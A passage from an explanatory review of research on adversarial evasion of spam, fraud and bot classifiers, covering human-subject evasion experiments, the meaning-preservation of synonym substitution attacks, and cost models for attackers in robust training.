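| Lenient | 2 | 20 | 50 | 11% | 26% |
| Strict | 30 | 0 | 0 | 15% | 15% |

The defender chooses the strict filter because its reported error is lower, but this filter blocks 28 more legitimate emails than the lenient one and makes more mistakes overall. Retraining can cause similar harm. If the simulated spammer keeps replacing "cash" with "cost", the filter learns to treat "cost" as a sign of spam, although mostly legitimate senders use it.

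### How people edit spam

Whether this happens in practice depends on which edits attackers make. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) asked 265 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to get spam past a filter. Each task started from one of ten spam or phishing emails, and the participant had 20 attempts to write a version that would pass the filter while staying close to the original. After each attempt, participants learned whether the email had passed and, if so, received a score that fell exponentially with the cost of the edits. They earned $1 to $5 per task, depending on their best score.

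The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that used 500 words as features and was about 91% accurate. In some tasks, it reversed its decision at random 10% of the time. The researchers also chose at random whether to calculate the score with a unit-cost distance or with the 2014 equivalence-based formula. In the equivalence-based formula, a word's class contained its WordNet synonyms and any words that differed from it by one or two characters. Participants did not know which filter or score they had.

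Most attempts failed. The filter blocked 77% of them without the random reversals and 82% with them. The average scores, which the researchers rescaled to run from 10 to 100, were as follows:

| Filter | Scored by distance | Scored by equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| No random reversals | 24.0 | 30.1 |
| Random reversals | 20.0 | 20.6 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Ke and colleagues think the random reversals shrank the difference partly because people made fewer substitutions when the filter was unpredictable (47% of edits, versus 52%). Even the larger difference is weak evidence that free swaps help people evade a filter. The equivalence-based formula often gives the same edited email a lower cost, so scores could rise without any change in what people wrote.

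Synonyms made up less than 3% of all edits, while character substitutions made up over 45%. Ke and colleagues caution that some of the character substitutions may have been accidental, because many words are only a few characters apart. If someone deletes "cash" from one sentence and adds "cost" to another, the formula counts these unrelated edits as a free swap. In just over 22% of the two-character substitutions, the new word was not in the dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling. The rest produced real words, an unknown share of which were probably unrelated to the words they supposedly replaced.

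The low share of synonyms suggests that a defender with long synonym lists is preparing for edits that people seldom make. But it does not prove that synonyms are costly, because participants may not have thought of them, and nobody had told them that synonyms might count as free.

The experiment also offers some support for the 2014 advice to keep more features. People found it harder to evade the filter when it used a larger share of the words in the original email. But the researchers used only ten emails and did not assign this share at random, so other differences between the emails could explain part of the effect.

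### Volunteers, spammers and optimisers

Ke and colleagues would have preferred to study spammers but could not recruit enough of them. They point to evidence that experiments on Mechanical Turk often give the same results as laboratory experiments. That evidence compares two groups of ordinary people, so it doesn't show that either behaves like spammers.

Spammers have more practice and more money at stake than the participants, and they can make more than 20 attempts. The participants got better at evading the filter with practice, so more practice would probably have helped them further. A spammer also needs only one successful version, which can then go to millions of people, so a filter that blocks 77% of attempts doesn't stop 77% of spammers. Ke and colleagues assumed that evasion was mostly manual because they knew of no general-purpose tools for it. That assumption is now outdated,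 since a language model can write dozens of versions of an email in seconds.

Spammers may be more constrained than the volunteers in one respect. The volunteers' score rewarded keeping the original email's words, but nobody checked whether the edited version would still persuade a reader to buy something.

Li and colleagues found that these people were significantly less successful at evading a filter than the optimising attackers in the study's simulations. They concluded that simulated attacks probably overstate the risk considerably in many settings. The comparison is rough because the simulated attackers could calculate how each edit would change the filter's score, while the people had to learn from 20 attempts. It also provides little evidence about equivalence classes in particular, because the main simulations used a distance-based cost. The people therefore did worse than even an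 attacker penalised for every synonym.

The model of human behaviour that Li and colleagues used for retraining first predicts whether a person will change each word, using the person's last two attempts, the feedback on them and demographic information. It then predicts whether the person will replace each deleted word. For the filter without random reversals, it predicted average scores of 28.6 by distance and 31.6 by equivalence, underestimating the difference between them.

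In a test on the Enron emails, the retrained filter was about equally effective no matter how many attempts the simulated person made. The same model produced both the simulated person and the training examples, so the test was easier than facing real edits. This training avoids blocking legitimate email to stop edits that people don't make, but a spammer who is better than the volunteers at finding edits may still get through.

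### Do synonym swaps keep the meaning?

Automated synonym attacks have a different weakness, which is that many of their synonyms are poor. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) studied TextFooler and a similar attack, GeneticAttack. Both choose replacements close to the original word in an embedding space designed to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Even so, TextFooler turned a film review's "riveting" into "baffling" and its "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike".

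The researchers asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. In a grammar check, 38% of the altered texts contained new errors.

They then made TextFooler stricter by requiring closer synonyms and more similar sentences, and by rejecting changes that introduced grammatical errors. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of the apparent vulnerability came from changes that readers would not have accepted. Dyrmishi and colleagues' tests of hardened models may also overstate vulnerability, because they used TextFooler too and some of the misclassified texts had probably lost their original meaning.

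Overestimating the attacker should harm training, and Morris and colleagues also observed this harm. Adding TextFooler's original examples to the training data made a model less accurate, while adding examples from the stricter version did not.

Other research supports this. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four common ways of choosing replacement words each produced many that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Methods based on WordNet did not account for words having several senses. WordNet supplied the synonyms for Dalvi and colleagues' spammer in 2004 and for the scores in Ke and colleagues' experiment, so those classes may also have been too wide.

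*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that people generally disagreed that the replacement word kept the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. Some attacks in that study use a language model to find words that fit in a sentence. This does not reliably produce synonyms, because "cheap" and "expensive" fit equally well in most sentences about prices.

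However, the answer depends on what researchers ask people to judge. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people judged only whether a text was positive or negative, and a review can stay positive even if some of its details change. After synonym substitution, 85% of the original texts kept the same sentiment, as did 71% of the texts on which the substitution fooled the classifier.

For spam, the relevant test is whether the email still sells the product, and none of these studies measured that. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) separates whether an altered text still belongs to its original class from whether readers suspect that a computer has altered it. A spammer may only need the text to stay in its class. Morris and colleagues give the similar example of people who download an illegal copy of a PDF, knowing that someone has altered it but not minding as long as the meaning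 survives. A misspelled or ungrammatical email that fails the researchers' standards could therefore still be worth sending, and the fall from over 80% to under 20% may exaggerate how far the threat to a spam filter shrinks.

### How much substitution can a message survive?

One reviewer of the 2014 paper asked whether spam could contain so many substitutions that not even very gullible people would believe it. If so, a defender could ignore spam with more substitutions than that. The reviewer suggested representing this limit with a threshold or with a cost that rises faster than the number of substitutions.

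Li and Vorobeychik replied that this was why their model had a cost budget, although the right budget was still an open question. But a budget does not help when swaps are free. Emails with one misspelled word or fifty both cost nothing, so both are within any budget. Only the definition of the classes limits such an attacker, and it can specify which words are interchangeable but not how many swaps a reader will tolerate.

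Assigning a cost to each swap would restore the limit. If each swap costs 0.5, a budget of 5 allows ten swaps. The cost could also rise with each swap, as the reviewer suggested, because readers may overlook one misspelling but not a whole email of them. If k swaps cost 0.1k² in total, the first costs 0.1, the tenth costs 1.9, and a budget of 5 allows seven swaps.

Setting these costs from response rates would be difficult because sales are rare. *The economics of spam* describes a campaign with only 28 sales. An edit that put off a fifth of those buyers would reduce the total to about 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clicks are more common and would give a clearer signal, but a click doesn't show that the reader trusts the offer enough to pay.

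### A price for each substitution

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, provide a general way to include such prices. They describe the attacker's options as a transformation graph. Each point in the graph is a possible input, such as an email, and each arrow is an edit that the attacker can make, with its own cost. The cost of turning the ideal instance into another email is the total along the cheapest route:

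c(x', x^A) = min over all routes from x^A to x' of the sum of the costs of the arrows.

If no route exists, the attacker can't produce that email. Each arrow goes only one way, so adding a word can cost more than removing it, or one of the two can be impossible.

This graph can represent both kinds of cost function in the spam problem. If the only arrows add or remove single words, the lowest-cost path changes each differing word once, and its cost is the weighted l1 distance. Adding an arrow for each swap within a class gives the attacker a shortcut. With unit weights, as the cost of these swaps falls towards 0, the total cost approaches the cleaner version of the equivalence-based function. Kulynych and colleagues require every arrow to have a positive cost, so zero-cost swaps are a limiting case.

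The defender can also assign each swap its own cost. In the five-word example, "cash" is a good substitute for "money", but "gratis" may put off more readers than "free" does. Suppose the first swap costs 0.2 and the second costs 1.5, while adding or deleting a word still costs 1.

| Price of "money" to "cash" | Price of "free" to "gratis" | Minimal evasion cost | Lowest-cost evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
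| 0 | 0 | 0 | Make both swaps |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Swap "money" for "cash", then delete "free" or add "meeting" |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Delete both words, or delete "money" and add "meeting" |

With a budget of 1, the defender counts this email as missed if swaps are free and as caught under the other two sets of prices. The defender can give the swap from "cash" to "cost" a high price or leave out its arrow, so a doubtful substitute doesn't have to be either free or impossible.

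A uniform-cost search finds the lowest-cost evasion by examining emails in order of cost until one passes the filter. This can take too long, because the number of possible emails multiplies with each edit. A* search is faster because it orders emails by their cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. It still finds the minimum as long as the estimate is never too high. For a linear filter, the distance to the filter's boundary is a suitable estimate if each arrow's cost equals the distance it covers.

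This condition fails when swaps have a low cost. In the five-word filter, the estimate is the distance from the ideal email to the boundary, 5/3, which exceeds the minimal evasion cost of 1.2 in the second row. A* could therefore stop at an evasion that does not have the minimal cost. A defender who assigns swaps a low cost needs a lower estimate or the slower search.

Kulynych and colleagues tested their method on a linear classifier that detects automated Twitter accounts with 88% accuracy. An attacker needed 2.2 changes on average to make a bot look human. The researchers compared the minimal costs with a common distance-based estimate, which lets features take values no account could have. The true minimal cost was up to 26 times as high as this estimate, and up to 486 times as high when the attacker wanted the classifier to be at least 75% confident that the account was human. A distance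 can therefore overestimate the attacker too, if it allows changes that are impossible in practice.

### Costs in money

The same researchers then measured cost using prices from online services instead of the number of changes. A ghostwritten tweet or reply cost about $2, and a retweet or like about $0.025. The attacker could change an account only by buying more of these. 70% of the detected bots could evade the classifier, at an average cost of $35.70 and a range of $0.02 to $281.60. Only 19% could do so if the classifier had to be 75% confident that the account was human.

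A price in money makes it possible to ask whether an evasion is profitable. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, add the attacker's gain g(x), the income from getting input x past the classifier. An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ goes ahead only if

g(x) − c(x', x) ≥ τ.

This is the same as giving each input its own cost budget, g(x) − τ. A fraudster can spend more on disguising a $2,000 payment than a $200 one. The defender no longer has to guess one budget for all attackers, but still has to estimate the gains.

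The researchers attacked three kinds of classifier on each of two data sets, one of financial transactions and one of Twitter accounts. The average success rates show how much the limit on spending matters:

| Limit on the attacker's spending | Fraudulent transactions | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed budget ($10 for fraud, $1,000 for bots) | 45% | 80% |
| Higher fixed budget ($30 for fraud, $10,000 for bots) | 57% | 85% |
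| No more than the gain | 56% | 22% |
| No limit | 68% | 87% |

A defender who ignored the attacker's gain would overestimate the success rate about fourfold for Twitter bots. The overestimate would be much smaller for fraud, because most successful evasions there were also profitable.

Kireev and colleagues assume that the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each feature. With one feature per word, replacing "money" with "cash" would therefore again count as two changes. The defender could instead use one feature for the whole class of synonyms, with the values "money", "cash" and "neither". Changing "money" to "cash" could then cost 0.2, and changing it to "neither" could cost 1. This works as long as an email contains at most one word from each class.

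Cost-aware tree ensembles, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, use a simpler model of the attacker. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data by comparing one feature with a threshold. According to Kireev and colleagues, the defender limits how far the attacker can move each feature, and the limit can depend on the feature's current value. The defender can then easily work out which inputs an attacker could push across a given split. But each limit applies separately, so changing ten features is no harder for the attacker than changing one. With word classes as features, such a limit would allow any number of permitted swaps at no cost, which is the same problem that free swaps cause.

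Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs to know only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a classifier that withstands attackers at those costs also withstands attackers who have to pay more. Treating swaps as free gives the most cautious lower bound, but too much caution can reduce accuracy. On the fraud data, an undefended classifier was 75.5% accurate, and one that ignored every feature the attacker could change was 68.5% accurate. Training against a $30 budget lowered accuracy so much that the defender would have done better to ignore those features. But training against a $10 budget when attackers could spend $1,000 left the attackers a high profit.

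Training against attackers who seek a profit gave a better balance between accuracy and robustness. On a data set of home loan applications, it reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy, even though the defender prepared only for attackers who wanted a profit of at least $1 million. It also protected reasonably well against attackers with a fixed budget. Training against a fixed budget protected less reliably against profit-seeking attackers, and on the loan data it sometimes increased their profit.
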